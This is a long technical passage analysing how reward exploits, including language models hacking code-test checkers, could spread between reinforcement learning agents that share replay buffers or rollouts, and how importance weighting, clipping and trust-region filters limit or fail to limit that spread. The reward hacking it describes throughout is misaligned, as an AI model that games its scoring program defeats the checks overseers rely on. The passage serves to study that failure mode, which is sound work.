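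This test runs continuously in Ape-X. The actors' weights and the buffer's contents are both recent, so nearly all the data counts as the learner's own by the standard of the tandem experiments, except for the actors' extra random moves. The tandem effect should therefore give an Ape-X system very little protection against adopting an exploit. No published experiment has checked this for an exploit, but it follows from Ape-X's design and from the result that the gap closed when half the data was the learner's own.

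The case is harder when the fault is confined to one copy of the environment. Suppose "loop" gives a reward of 5 to the source actor and nothing to the others, and rewards are unclipped. The other 359 actors sometimes loop by chance, and together they produce about 12 times as many "loop" records as the source does. The average reward for "loop" across all the records is therefore 0.38, well below the reward of 1 for "finish". Prioritised replay would sample the source's surprising rewards more often and raise the estimate to about 0.7, still too low to change the shared policy.

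If the false payoff lies at the end of a long sequence, random moves almost never reach it, so the source supplies nearly every record of it. The estimate rises, the shared network switches to the sequence, and hundreds of actors try it and get nothing. The estimate then falls, and they stop. Their failures soon leave the buffer, while the source, if it runs a fixed script, keeps adding successes. The cycle could then repeat. This is a prediction from the update rule, and nobody seems to have looked for it in a running system. An operator who sees logged reward dip at regular intervals might check for a faulty environment copy.

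The best-measured case of a learner's own actors building on borrowed data uses human demonstrations. In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) built eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, each requiring a long series of steps before any significant reward. R2D2, with 256 actors and at least 10 billion steps of play, never earned a positive reward on any of them. R2D3, which adds to R2D2 a second buffer with 100 human demonstrations per task, learned six of the eight tasks and matched or exceeded the human players on four.

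Only a small part of each training batch came from the demonstrations, and lower demonstration ratios consistently did better in a comparison of four ratios across 120 trained agents. The demonstrations also changed what the actors did long before any reward arrived. In a task that requires pushing a block onto a sensor, R2D3's actors were staying near the relevant objects and moving the blocks after 5 billion steps, although they did not start to learn from reward until about 20 billion.

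This suggests that a learner can acquire a many-step behaviour from a small share of another player's data, provided that its own actors can practise it. The evidence is limited for exploits because the demonstrations showed the intended solution, covered 100 varied episodes and, unlike a source actor's records in Ape-X, stayed available throughout training.

One of the six solutions was an exploit. The task was to stack two blocks so that one of them kept touching a sensor on the wall, and every demonstrator did it that way. R2D3 instead learned to press a block against the sensor in a precise way that left the sensor active after contact ended. The demonstrations didn't contain this trick, but they had led the actors to the blocks and the sensor, where the actors could find the bug themselves. Several actors in a shared system could end up with the same exploit in this way, because shared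 data led them all to the same part of the environment.

### Separate learners on one buffer

When several learners share a buffer, each generates only a small part of the data it learns from. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, trained ten Q-learners with separate networks on one buffer. Each learner played a tenth of the episodes and learned from all of them. Across 55 Atari games, the individual learners scored clearly worse than a single agent with the same total amount of data, both overall and in most games.

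To isolate the cause, Lin and colleagues ran a tandem in which the second agent played 10% of the episodes. It still fell well short of the first agent, by about as much as the ten learners fell short of the single one. This fits the tandem results of Ostrovski and colleagues, in which the gap shrank when the second agent generated 10–20% of its training data and disappeared when it generated half. In a nine-agent sweep like Schmitt and colleagues', each agent contributes about 11% of the data, so a Q-learner there would be in the range where learning from the others is difficult.

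An exploit should therefore spread less reliably among separate learners than the toy calculation implies, and some learners may miss it. But having 10% of its data come from its own play may be plenty for a learner to test one particular action. Once its estimate for "loop" is the highest in its state, it will loop on nearly every visit, and a few payoffs will confirm the choice. Lin and colleagues measured the difficulty of learning a whole game, in which the learner has to get many estimates right.

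Their results also suggest that wider coverage helps. The ten learners outscored the second agent in the 10% tandem, even though learning from more policies gave them more mismatch. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of situations in the data.

Measures that make sharing work better would probably also help an exploit spread. Lin and colleagues had each network predict the other learners' values as a side task, which improved the individual learners. In a simulated walking task with a small buffer, this reduced their gap to a single agent from about 3,000 points to about 500. The side task was meant to help each network learn from data the others had collected, and that data would include any exploit they had found.

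Weighting borrowed data by similarity may have the opposite effect. Saglam, Cicek and colleagues (2022) used this weighting in *Safe and Robust Experience Sharing for Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, with pairs of agents that learned continuous control tasks, such as making a simulated body walk. Each agent has a value network and a separate network that picks the action. For each batch of its partner's transitions, the learner computes the actions it would have taken in the same states and compares them with the recorded ones. It then multiplies the update from those transitions by a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower the more the actions differ. The paired agents did better than a single agent in every task tested.

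A partner that exploits in every episode would act very differently from a recipient that does not exploit, so its data would get a low weight. But the method computes one weight for all the borrowed transitions in a batch, so a few exploit steps among many ordinary ones would get nearly full weight. Saglam and colleagues also prove that Q-learning with their weighting still converges to the optimal value function, so in principle the weighting delays the learning of a high-reward exploit but does not prevent it.

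### Learners that never act

Extrapolation error is worst when an operator trains a new policy entirely on an older system's logs. Fujimoto and colleagues tested a case similar to learning from an agent that has found an exploit. They trained an agent on a million transitions from a single expert. It soon moved away from the expert's actions towards others that it wrongly valued more highly, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar problem on Atari, where existing algorithms trained on one policy's data did worse than both that policy and an agent that could play the games itself.

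An ordinary Q-learner trained on an exploiter's logs may therefore fail to reproduce the exploit, but this offers little protection because its other behaviour will be unreliable too. The learner also cannot detect that a recorded reward was false.

Methods that repair offline learning remove this accidental barrier. Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy restricts the learner to actions similar to those in the data. They prove that, in a deterministic environment with a finite number of states, the restricted form of Q-learning performs at least as well as the policy that produced the data when it starts from any state in the data. If that policy used an exploit, the guarantee includes the reward logged for the exploit. A team that switches to a cautious offline method to avoid erratic behaviour should expect it to copy exploits more faithfully.

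### Memory that does not match the recording

A recurrent learner faces a further obstacle, because the right action can depend on what happened earlier in the episode. Kapturowski et al. dealt with stale memory states in R2D2, and these should be a bigger problem between separate learners. Nothing makes two networks with different starting weights encode the same event in the same way, so one network's stored memory is probably meaningless to another.

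R2D3 replays sequences of 80 steps with the memory set to zero at the start, rather than restored from a stored state. It uses the first 40 steps only to rebuild the memory and trains on the last 40. The memory therefore holds nothing from before the sequence began. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that this is why R2D3 never solved two tasks, the ones that demanded the most memory. An exploit that depends on an event hundreds of steps earlier might fail to spread for the same reason, while one that depends only on what is currently visible would not be affected.

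Lost context can also make an exploit look better than it is. Suppose "loop" pays 5 only if a light at the start of the episode was red, which happens one time in ten, and the source has learned to loop only then. Every "loop" record in the buffer then has a payoff of 5. A recipient that cannot see the light in its replayed sequences learns that looping always pays 5 and starts to loop in every episode. Its own attempts average only 0.5, less than the 1 for "finish", so it will give up the exploit unless it learns to remember the light. A passive recipient would keep the false estimate because it makes no attempts of its own.

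## Judging whether a policy-gradient learner will adopt another agent's exploit

A policy-gradient learner adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly, without first estimating what each action is worth. Many of these learners multiply each sample from another policy by the importance weight π/μ, the recipient's probability of taking the action divided by the source's. On average, the source's exploit then changes the recipient's policy no more than the recipient's own occasional attempts would in the same state, a protection Q-learning lacks. But the weight does not correct for which states the source visits, and practical systems often clip it, compute it from incorrect probabilities or omit it.

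### How the weight cancels the source's preference

In a single state, the learner changes its network weights in the direction that raises its expected reward:

∇J = Σ π(a) · A(a) · ∇log π(a)

Here A(a) is the *advantage*, the reward for action a minus the average reward the policy expects in that state, and ∇log π(a) is the direction that makes a more likely. A learner that samples its own actions draws each one with frequency π(a), so it only has to average A · ∇log π over its samples. Samples from a source arrive with frequency μ(a) instead. Multiplying each one by π(a)/μ(a) gives

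Σ μ(a) · (π(a)/μ(a)) · A(a) · ∇log π(a) = Σ π(a) · A(a) · ∇log π(a)

The source's preferences cancel out, provided it sometimes takes every action that the recipient might take.

In the finish/loop example, suppose the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of choosing "loop". For a recipient that loops 1% of the time, ∇log π is 0.99 for "loop" and −0.01 for "finish". Its expected reward is 1.04, so the advantage is 3.96 for "loop" and −0.04 for "finish".

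| Sample from the source | Frequency | Weight π/μ | Push towards "loop", weighted | Push towards "loop", unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loop | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.0392 | 3.53 |
| finish | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.0004 | under 0.0001 |
| total | | | 0.0396 | 3.53 |

The source supplies 90 times as many "loop" samples as the recipient's own play would, but the weights make each count for a ninetieth as much. Without the weights, the gradient toward "loop" is about 89 times larger.

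Weighting delays adoption of the exploit but does not prevent it. With a step size of 0.1, a recipient that follows the average weighted update loops half the time after about 270 updates, the same number it would need if it learned only from its own play. Without weighting, it reaches that rate after about 19 updates.

Shared data makes the recipient's progress towards the exploit steadier, even when it doesn't speed up that progress on average. In 32 visits of its own, the recipient has a 72% chance of never looping and so of learning almost nothing about the exploit. The same number of visits by the source would contain about 29 loops, each moving the recipient slightly towards the exploit.

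The calculation also depends on the system recording μ correctly. If a scripted actor stores the learner's probability for "loop" instead of its own, the ratio is 1 and the push goes back up to its full value of 3.53. An auditor who sees importance weights in the code should still check the stored probabilities against how often the source takes each action.

### What the weight leaves uncorrected

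The equality holds within one state, but the recipient's updates come from the states the source visited. Suppose the recipient enters the corridor's side room, where "loop" is available, in 2% of episodes, and the source always enters it. Even with exact weights, the source's data then pushes the recipient towards "loop" 50 times as strongly per episode as the recipient's own play does. Removing this difference would also require multiplying by the ratio for every earlier choice that led to the state. Over a long episode, that product can become enormous or shrink almost to zero, which makes the updates very noisy.

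This matters most for exploits that take many moves. If an exploit takes 30 moves and the learner has a 10% chance of making each correct move, its own play would complete the sequence about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The source's rollouts, however, include every state in the sequence, so the learner can train on all of them, including the last. If the final move gives a reward of 5 and the alternatives give 1, the weighted push towards it is 0.1 × (5 − 1.4) = 0.36 per visit, nine times the push in the one-move example. As the learner picks up the last move, its value estimate for that state rises, and the move before it starts to look better than its alternatives.

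An importance weight therefore protects the recipient well when the exploit includes an action that the recipient is very unlikely to take. It provides little protection when each action is fairly likely and only the whole sequence is rare. One actor's discovery also matters most in this second case, because the other actors would not find the exploit by chance.

### Clipping in V-trace

A weight can also be so large that one sample dominates a batch. In the example, one "finish" sample from the source counts 9.9 times, and a rarer action could count thousands of times. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced V-trace, which clips the weights, for a system in which many actors collect rollouts for a central learner. Each actor copies the learner's policy at the start of a rollout and sends back the actions, rewards and action probabilities. The learner may have made several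 updates by then, so the two policies can differ slightly.

V-trace updates an estimate V(s) of the total reward to expect from state s. Its target is

v(s) = V(s) + ρ · [r + γV(s′) − V(s)] + γ · c · [v(s′) − V(s′)]

where ρ and c are both the ratio π/μ, cut off at an upper limit that is usually 1. The first bracket is the TD error for the current step. The second carries back what happened later in the rollout. The policy update then multiplies each sample's advantage by ρ.

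In IMPALA as designed, the correction has little effect on an exploit, because all actors run near-copies of one policy and most ratios are close to 1. An actor that loops is part of the learner's own exploration. The ratios matter when a scripted actor or a separately trained agent contributes rollouts.

Espeholt and colleagues show that, with clipping, V converges to the value of a policy between π and μ instead of the value of π. Schmitt and colleagues call this policy the implied policy. When the clipping limit is 1, the implied policy gives each action a probability proportional to the smaller of π(a) and μ(a). The smaller probability is 0.01 for "loop" and 0.1 for "finish", so the implied policy loops 0.01/0.11 = 9% of the time. Its value is 0.09 × 5 + 0.91 × 1 = 1.36, compared with the recipient's true value of 1.04.

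The direct push towards "loop" hardly changes, at 0.036 instead of the exact 0.0396. The higher estimate has more effect one step earlier, in the corridor, where leaving yields 1. At the true value, entering is worth 0.99 × 1.04 = 1.03, which is 0.03 more than leaving. With V-trace's estimate, it is worth 1.35, or 0.35 more. The recipient's push towards the place where the exploit is available is therefore about 12 times as strong as it should be.

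These figures assume that every record of the finish/loop state comes from the source. If an eighth came from the recipient's own play, the estimate would settle near 1.18. V-trace also limits the effect of a single rollout. When the source enters and loops, the estimated return for "enter" is about 1.07, because the importance weight shrinks the temporal-difference error from looping. Ape-X would use 4.95 because it has no such weight.

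Schmitt and colleagues prove that clipping can also make a learner choose the wrong action. In their counterexample, two actions are worth 2 and 5, the behaviour policy takes the better one 10% of the time, and the learner takes each equally often. Clipping cuts the better action's effective value from 5 to 1, so the learner moves to the worse one. Clipping lowers the effective value of any action the learner takes more often than the behaviour policy does. Applied to the exploit, the same formula leaves "loop" at 5 and reduces "finish" from 1 to about 0.1.

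Their proof leaves out the subtraction of expected reward that most implementations use. In a one-state problem, subtracting V-trace's converged value estimate corrects the direction of the policy gradient in both their counterexample and the finish/loop example, but the value estimates remain inflated.

### Separate agents on one buffer

Schmitt and colleagues ran the main study of distinct policy-gradient agents sharing a buffer, using LASER, a system they built on V-trace. They found that unfiltered sharing failed on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world. Ten agents with different settings wrote to a buffer of 10 million observations. Each agent drew 87.5% of its training batch from the buffer and the rest from its own new experience. Sharing still failed when they raised the clipping limit, which reduces the bias but makes updates noisier.

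Before any filtering, about 21% of a recipient's batch would come from its own play and about 8.75% from each of the other nine agents. Sampling was uniform, so a surprising exploit would not be sampled more often than other experience. Schmitt and colleagues avoided prioritised replay partly because a TD error depends on one agent's estimates and has no clear meaning for a group.

The recipient needed its own fresh data. In a test without sharing, an agent that drew its whole batch from replay did much worse than one that used fresh data for an eighth of it. This resembles the tandem effect in Q-learning. In both cases, a modest share of on-policy data was enough for stable learning.

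LASER's filter, the trust region, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far apart two policies are in a given state. This is the average of log(π(a)/other(a)) over the actions π takes, and it is zero when the policies match. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the learner drops the transition from every update. It also ends the multi-step return there and uses its own value estimate for the rest, so a rejected payoff cannot raise the estimates for earlier states.

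With the filter, sharing became useful. Its large lead on Atari at 50 million steps may mainly reflect faster learning, because at 200 million steps the sharing sweep reached a median of 448% of human level, compared with 431% for a single LASER agent with a tuned schedule. On DMLab-30, sharing raised the median from 95.4% to 97.2%.

Whether the filter would reject an exploit depends on which comparison the code makes. The main text compares π with the implied policy, while the pseudocode compares π with μ. For a source that loops 90% of the time, the two give very different answers:

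| Recipient's probability of looping | Divergence from the implied policy | Divergence from the source's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 2.22 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, the first measure would accept the source's data for the 1% recipient and the second would reject it. The first measure is meant to catch data that would distort the value estimate, and a recipient that almost never loops has an implied policy close to its own. The first measure therefore accepts the exploit data most readily for such a recipient, though the importance weight is also smallest in that case.

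The second measure can still let the exploit through, because it compares the recipient's policy with the source's policy at the time the source acted. If the source learned the exploit gradually, its early records come from a policy much closer to the recipient's. When the source looped 5% of the time, its divergence from the recipient, which looped 1% of the time, was only 0.02, so those records would pass the filter and could start moving the recipient towards the exploit.

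Neither measure uses the reward, so a recipient would reject a useful discovery as readily as an exploit if both required the same change in behaviour. It would accept an exploit that required only small changes in each state. The improvement from sharing shows that plenty of useful experience passed the filter, so some exploits could probably pass too, though Schmitt and colleagues did not test this.

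LASER also stores whole episodes and replays each from the beginning through the recipient's current network, which rebuilds a recurrent agent's memory. An exploit that depends on an event hundreds of steps earlier could therefore transfer more easily than in R2D3, which resets the memory at the start of each replayed sequence.

### Agents that learn from one another's new rollouts

Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that act together in one environment. Their method, SEAC, gives every agent its own network and trains it on all agents' latest rollouts. With g standing for an ordinary policy-gradient update, agent i's update is

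g(own rollout) + λ · Σ (πᵢ/πₖ) · g(agent k's rollout)

The sum covers all the other agents, and the weights are unclipped. With λ set to 1, another agent's experience counts fully once the ratio has corrected it. The value estimates use the same weights, so they would converge to 1.04 in the finish/loop state, compared with 1.36 under V-trace.

SEAC did well where rewards were rare. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, it averaged 24.0 deliveries per episode, compared with 13.8 for agents that learned separately and 9.5 for agents that shared one network. In a chase that gave a reward only when at least two predators cornered the prey, SEAC scored 1.93, while both baselines stayed at about zero. In the warehouse, SEAC began to improve after roughly 1/N as many steps as separate learners needed, where N is the number of agents.

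This speed-up occurs because SEAC adds the agents' updates together, with weighting making another agent's data equivalent to the learner's own. In the finish/loop state, four agents' rollouts would give each learner an update four times as large as its own rollout would. On average, the exploiting agent would contribute no more per visit than a non-exploiting one, but the whole group would still learn the exploit about four times sooner than agents training alone.

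SEAC's importance weights mostly stayed between 0.5 and 1.5. The ratio of 0.011 in the finish/loop example is far below that range. Agents that share experience from the start seem to stay similar, so the weights seldom have much to correct. If an exploit appeared in such a group, the agents would probably move towards it together, and an auditor might never see a clear gap between source and recipient. Christianos and colleagues did not include a known exploit, and in the chase several agents could record the same success at once, so the results do not show a trick spreading from one agent to the others.

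The SEAC paper also tested sharing experience between Q-learners, which need no importance weights. Sharing raised returns on some tasks but helped less than in SEAC. In theory, the Q-learning update is more open to another agent's exploit, yet these learners made less use of the other agents' experience. The size of an update in a toy example therefore poorly predicts how much a deep network will learn from shared data.

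A deterministic policy for continuous control has no π/μ to compute, because it outputs one exact action, such as a set of joint torques, and assigns no useful probability to any other. Saglam and colleagues designed their similarity weighting, part of a system called DASE, for this case. It compares the differences between the two agents' actions with ordinary exploration noise and sets the weight to e^(−ρ), where ρ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.

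With a buffer of 100,000 transitions, removing the weight cut the average score of two agents learning to control a four-legged walker from 5,123 points to 818. This supports the LASER result that unfiltered data from another agent can ruin learning. With weighting, increasing the number of agents to ten raised the average to 5,877.

DASE's weight may not be able to suppress an exploit fully. The standard Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most about 0.69 in natural logarithms, and e^(−0.69) is about 0.5, so experience from completely different behaviour would still get a weight of about 0.5. However, Saglam and colleagues describe ρ as unbounded, with weights that can approach zero. An operator using DASE should check whether the code computes the standard divergence or an unbounded one.

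### An update that favours surprising successes

Importance weighting has a cost for ordinary learning, because it shrinks valuable discoveries along with exploits. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, proposes an update that keeps them. It is meant for systems whose actors run old weights, contain bugs or compute slightly different probabilities from the learner. It does not use μ at all, and multiplies each ordinary policy-gradient term by

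gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−A·ℓ)), with ℓ = −log π(a)

ℓ is the *surprisal*, which is large when the learner's policy gave the action a low probability. The gate is near 1 for an unlikely action with a good result, near 0 for an unlikely action with a bad result, and near one half for an action the policy already makes likely.

A new exploit fits the first description. In the finish/loop example, "loop" has a surprisal of 4.6 and an advantage of 3.96, so the gate is almost 1 and the push is 3.53, the same as with no weighting. Osband recommends scaling rewards to about one, but the gate is still 0.97 after dividing both rewards by 5.

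One of Osband's experiments comes close to planting a behaviour in the training data. A small transformer had to output five tokens in reverse order. Only a perfect answer earned a positive reward, and partial progress cost points, so the rewards did little to guide the network gradually toward the solution. Osband inserted perfect episodes from outside at various rates. When they made up one episode in a thousand, only the gated method made meaningful progress. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far each update can move the policy, needed about one in a hundred or more.

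The run had 100,000 episodes, so the lower rate amounts to about 100 inserted successes. That rate is below the 0.28% of experience that one of Ape-X's 360 actors contributes. The inserted answers were correct, but the update depends on their reward rather than their correctness, so a false success with the same reward would have had the same effect.

The comparison with PPO does not measure how much exact importance weighting suppresses rare successes. PPO's ratios were not a true correction, because they used the actor's stored probabilities for inserted episodes that did not come from the actor's policy. Osband's separate test with handwritten digits gives clearer evidence. It used the exact probabilities from actors whose parameters were up to 1,000 updates old. When a correct guess earned 1, a wrong guess earned nothing, and no baseline was subtracted, importance weighting did worse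 than no correction. Osband attributes this to the importance weights shrinking the updates from successes that the learner still considered unlikely.

Osband describes "false delight", his term for a misleading surprise, as the method's main failure mode and names reward hacking as one of its causes. Random errors did less harm, and replacing 1% of rewards with coin flips left the error low. An exploit earns reward every time, so its effect would not average out as the effect of coin flips does. He suggests capping surprisal, clipping advantages and adding ratio corrections where reliable probabilities exist. All his experiments used small models, and none ran a complete distributed system.

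### Whether avoiding an exploit protects an agent

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives an argument for thinking that an agent will not learn an exploit it never performs. His main claim is that a trained agent will not usually come to value reward itself. Reward changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. He first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but withdrew that as a general account of policy gradients.

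The part of Turner's essay relevant to exploits is about exploration. Some convergence theorems guarantee that a learner will find the behaviour with the highest reward, however remote. Turner compares this to an algorithm that would force a person to cross the world to take a very rewarding drug. He argues that real learners are not forced to do this because they do not try everything. An agent that never takes the drug never receives the reward that would strengthen drug-taking. He limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which learn from experience without planning through a model of the environment.

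Shared experience changes the premise, because another agent can take the drug and send its record to the learner. The average push towards "loop" then depends on the update rule and on how rarely the recipient loops:

| Update | Recipient loops 1% of the time | 0.01% | One time in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighting | 0.0396 | 0.0004 | 0.000004 |
| V-trace | 0.036 | 0.0004 | 0.000004 |
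| No weighting | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.60 |

With full weighting, Turner's conclusion largely holds. The push toward looping shrinks in proportion to the recipient's probability of looping. If that probability starts at one in a million, the recipient would need about 2.5 million average updates at a step size of 0.1 before it looped half the time. This protection depends on the probability staying low. Espeholt and colleagues add a bonus for varied behaviour, as many policy-gradient systems do, and this keeps unlikely actions from disappearing. In a sweep with different bonuses, the most exploratory agents would give the exploit the largest weights and probably adopt it first.

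The argument is weaker for an agent that never reaches the exploit. A recipient that stays out of the side room may have no tendency to refuse "loop" once inside. The source's rollouts train it on that room even though it doesn't go there itself, and a 10% chance of choosing the final move is enough for a substantial update toward it.

Without weighting, a recipient that avoids looping is not protected from learning to loop, because it adjusts its own probabilities as though it had chosen the source's actions. The push toward looping is slightly stronger for a recipient that almost never loops, and one that starts with a one-in-a-million probability of looping reaches 50% after about 45 average updates.

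Q-learning, which Turner's argument does not cover, does not prevent a learner from adopting the exploit either, because its update does not depend on which agent chose the action. The convergence theorems require that some agent try every action, and that agent can be a source actor rather than the recipient. A deep Q-learner may still fail to reproduce the exploit for the reasons that the tandem experiments revealed, but its own tendency to avoid the exploit is not one of them.

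Critics also dispute the argument as it applies to agents that learn alone. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern, who replied to Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The first commenter below Turner's essay agrees that learned policies probably do not purely optimise anything, but points out that training typically searches for policies that achieve a lot of reward. Much of this dispute is about the goals of a trained agent. For an exploit to spread, training only has to raise the probability of the rewarded action, and both sides accept that this can happen.

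The critics' case is strongest for agents that plan with a learned model of reward. If such a model trained on pooled records, it would learn from the source's data that looping gives a reward of 5. A planner searching for the highest predicted reward could then choose "loop" on its next visit, without any gradual change in its behavior. This follows from how planning works, but the experiments described here did not test it.

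Turner discusses an agent that presses its own reward button by chance early in training. He accepts that this could make further presses more likely, and advises keeping the button away until the agent can understand the effects of pressing it. If agents share experience, that precaution has to cover every agent that contributes data. He also expects a sufficiently reflective agent to decline to press the button, because pressing it would change what the agent cares about. The agent's own rollouts would then contain no presses, but if its learner trains on other agents' rollouts without weighting, their presses will still change its policy.

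## Judging the risk when language models train on one another's rollouts

In reinforcement learning, a language model's actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it writes. A rollout is a complete answer to a question, and a program usually scores it, for instance by running tests on submitted code. A widely used update compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question. If all the others fail, one answer borrowed from another model that passes by exploiting the scoring program can determine the whole update.

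As with shared replay buffers, no published experiment appears to have tracked whether a planted exploit spreads from one model to the others. The nearest evidence comes from models that imitated another model's answers, about 1% of which were hacks. Some of these models hacked on most problems once reinforcement learning began.

### How models come to train on text they did not write

Even a single model trains on rollouts that may come from weights several updates old, because large systems generate text on some machines while others update the weights. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trains teams of agents that all run one model and can send each other messages. Its update drops any token whose probability under the weights in training is less than 0.2 times or more than 5 times its probability under the weights that generated it. As in Ape-X, an exploit reaches every agent once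 the single learner has picked it up.

Other systems store rollouts in a replay buffer and train on them again, as *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay* does for language models. An exploit that passes the checker looks like any other success, so the buffer can keep supplying it after the model has stopped producing it.

Separate models can also exchange text. In distillation, one model learns to imitate answers written by another, usually stronger, model. In a swarm, many models train at the same time and send each other their rollouts.

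### One exploit among seven failures

The update in question is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the learner collects a group of answers and scores them, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of the answer then gets this advantage. If a model fails all eight attempts at a hard problem, every reward is 0 and equals the mean, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

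Now replace one failure with a borrowed answer that passes by an exploit. The mean rises to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.33. The exploit gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33 = +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. The whole update for this question now comes from the exploit, because without it there would have been none. (Dividing by the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger, gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

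In GRPO, the size of the exploit's extra reward makes no difference. If seven answers in the finish/loop example choose "finish" for a reward of 1 and one chooses "loop" for 5, the advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38. They would be the same if the reward for "loop" were 1.1. Such a small margin would considerably delay a Q-learner, but GRPO's normalization removes its effect. Rescaling rewards therefore gives no protection, and clipping them helps only if it makes the exploit's reward equal to the honest one.

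The recipient's own honest successes do help. The table shows a group of eight with one borrowed exploit:

| Honest passes among the other seven | Advantage of the exploit | Advantage of each honest pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | – |

An honest pass gets the same credit as the exploit, and the exploit has no effect if the recipient can already solve the problem every time. Most of the risk is in questions the recipient cannot solve, which are also the ones on which a source is likely to cheat.

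A reward with finer gradations can favour the exploit even over honest success. Jha and colleagues give a team a reward of 1 minus a penalty of up to 0.25 for the tokens it used. Suppose seven teams solve a problem honestly with 80% of their token allowance and score 0.80 each, while an eighth finds a shortcut, uses 10% and scores 0.975. After normalisation within the group, the shortcut has an advantage of +2.65 and each honest solution −0.38. Real teams would not all use the same number of tokens, so the gap would be smaller, but the shortcut would still be favoured.

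Jha and colleagues also assign each team's advantage to every token its members wrote. If one of four agents exploits the checker, the update makes its teammates' text more likely too, including messages unrelated to the exploit. This follows from the update rule, but they did not observe it, since their tasks had no known exploit.

### When ratio clipping limits the update

GRPO usually includes the clipping rule from PPO. With ρ as the ratio of a token's current probability to its recorded one, the learner maximises

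min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A)

For a token with a positive advantage, the gradient is ρ·A·∇log π until ρ exceeds 1 + ε_high, and zero above that. The lower limit does not apply to such a token, because the objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms.

How much this protects a recipient depends on which probability goes into the record. Suppose the exploit turns on one token that the source writes 90% of the time and the recipient 1% of the time:

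| Treatment of the borrowed token | Starting ratio | Push towards the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source's probability, 90% | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| Record the recipient's own probability, 1% | 1 | 2.65 |
| Record the source's probability and drop ratios outside 0.2–5 | 0.011 | 0 |

If the importance weight uses the source model's true probability for the text, it suppresses the exploit much as it did for a single action. If the recipient instead scores the text as though it had written it, the weight no longer suppresses the exploit, and only the upper clipping limit restrains the update. With ε_high at 0.28, a token in the borrowed answer that starts at 1% probability stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 1.28%.

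That limit resets with each batch. If a recipient received the exploit in every round and its probability of using it rose by a factor of 1.28 each time, that probability would go from 1% to 90% in 19 rounds. If the exploit needed five unlikely tokens, the probability of producing all five could rise 3.4-fold in a single round. One large step can also overshoot the limit. If the learner makes only one update per batch, the ratio is still exactly 1 when it computes the gradient, so clipping never takes effect.

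Dropping tokens gives stronger but incomplete protection. The deciding token has no effect, but the rest of the answer may be ordinary text with ratios close to 1, and it still receives the full +2.65. The recipient could therefore learn the reasoning that leads to an exploit before the exploit itself. Once its own probability for the deciding token reaches 18%, the ratio is 0.2 and the token is no longer dropped.

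### A swarm that exchanges rollouts

Amico, Passamani Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, describe Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization (SAPO), a method for separate small language models, called nodes, that exchange answers while they train. Each round works as follows:

1. A node draws some questions from its own set and writes several answers to each.
2. It broadcasts some of these questions to the swarm as plain text, together with the correct solution, all of its answers and a description of how to check them.
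3. It builds a training set from some of its own questions and some that it borrows from the swarm.
4. It scores all the answers with its own reward function.
5. It updates its weights with GRPO or another policy-gradient method.

SAPO thus shares each group of answers to a question as a whole, rather than adding individual borrowed answers to the recipient's own group.

The recipient computes the rewards itself, so a corrupted reward on the sender's machine cannot spread. But if every node runs the same flawed checker, they would all still reward the exploit. The sender supplies the answer key and the checking instructions, so a wrong answer key could also spread.

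The recipient re-encodes the borrowed text and computes token probabilities as if its own policy had written it, however unlikely the text is under that policy. As described, the importance ratio therefore starts at 1, and an answer doesn't get less weight because it came from another model.

In the main experiment, eight copies of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters trained for 2,000 rounds on nine kinds of puzzles, such as arithmetic, logic and calendar problems. Each copy trained on eight questions a round and wrote eight answers to each of its own questions. It discarded groups of answers in which every answer had an advantage of zero, then chose at random what to borrow from the rest.

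| Own questions per round | Borrowed questions per round | Total reward, all nodes | Relative to no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 854 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 | 1.7 |

An even split did best. Some of the gain may come from the discarding step rather than from other nodes' discoveries, since the nodes without sharing had to train on all their own groups, including the ones that gave no gradient.

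Rewards also fluctuated more as the share of borrowed questions grew, and with six borrowed questions the nodes repeatedly learned and forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that answers from weak nodes lower the performance of strong ones, and that the common pool gets worse when all nodes borrow a lot and contribute little. A recipient could learn and forget an exploit in the same way, so a single test might miss it.

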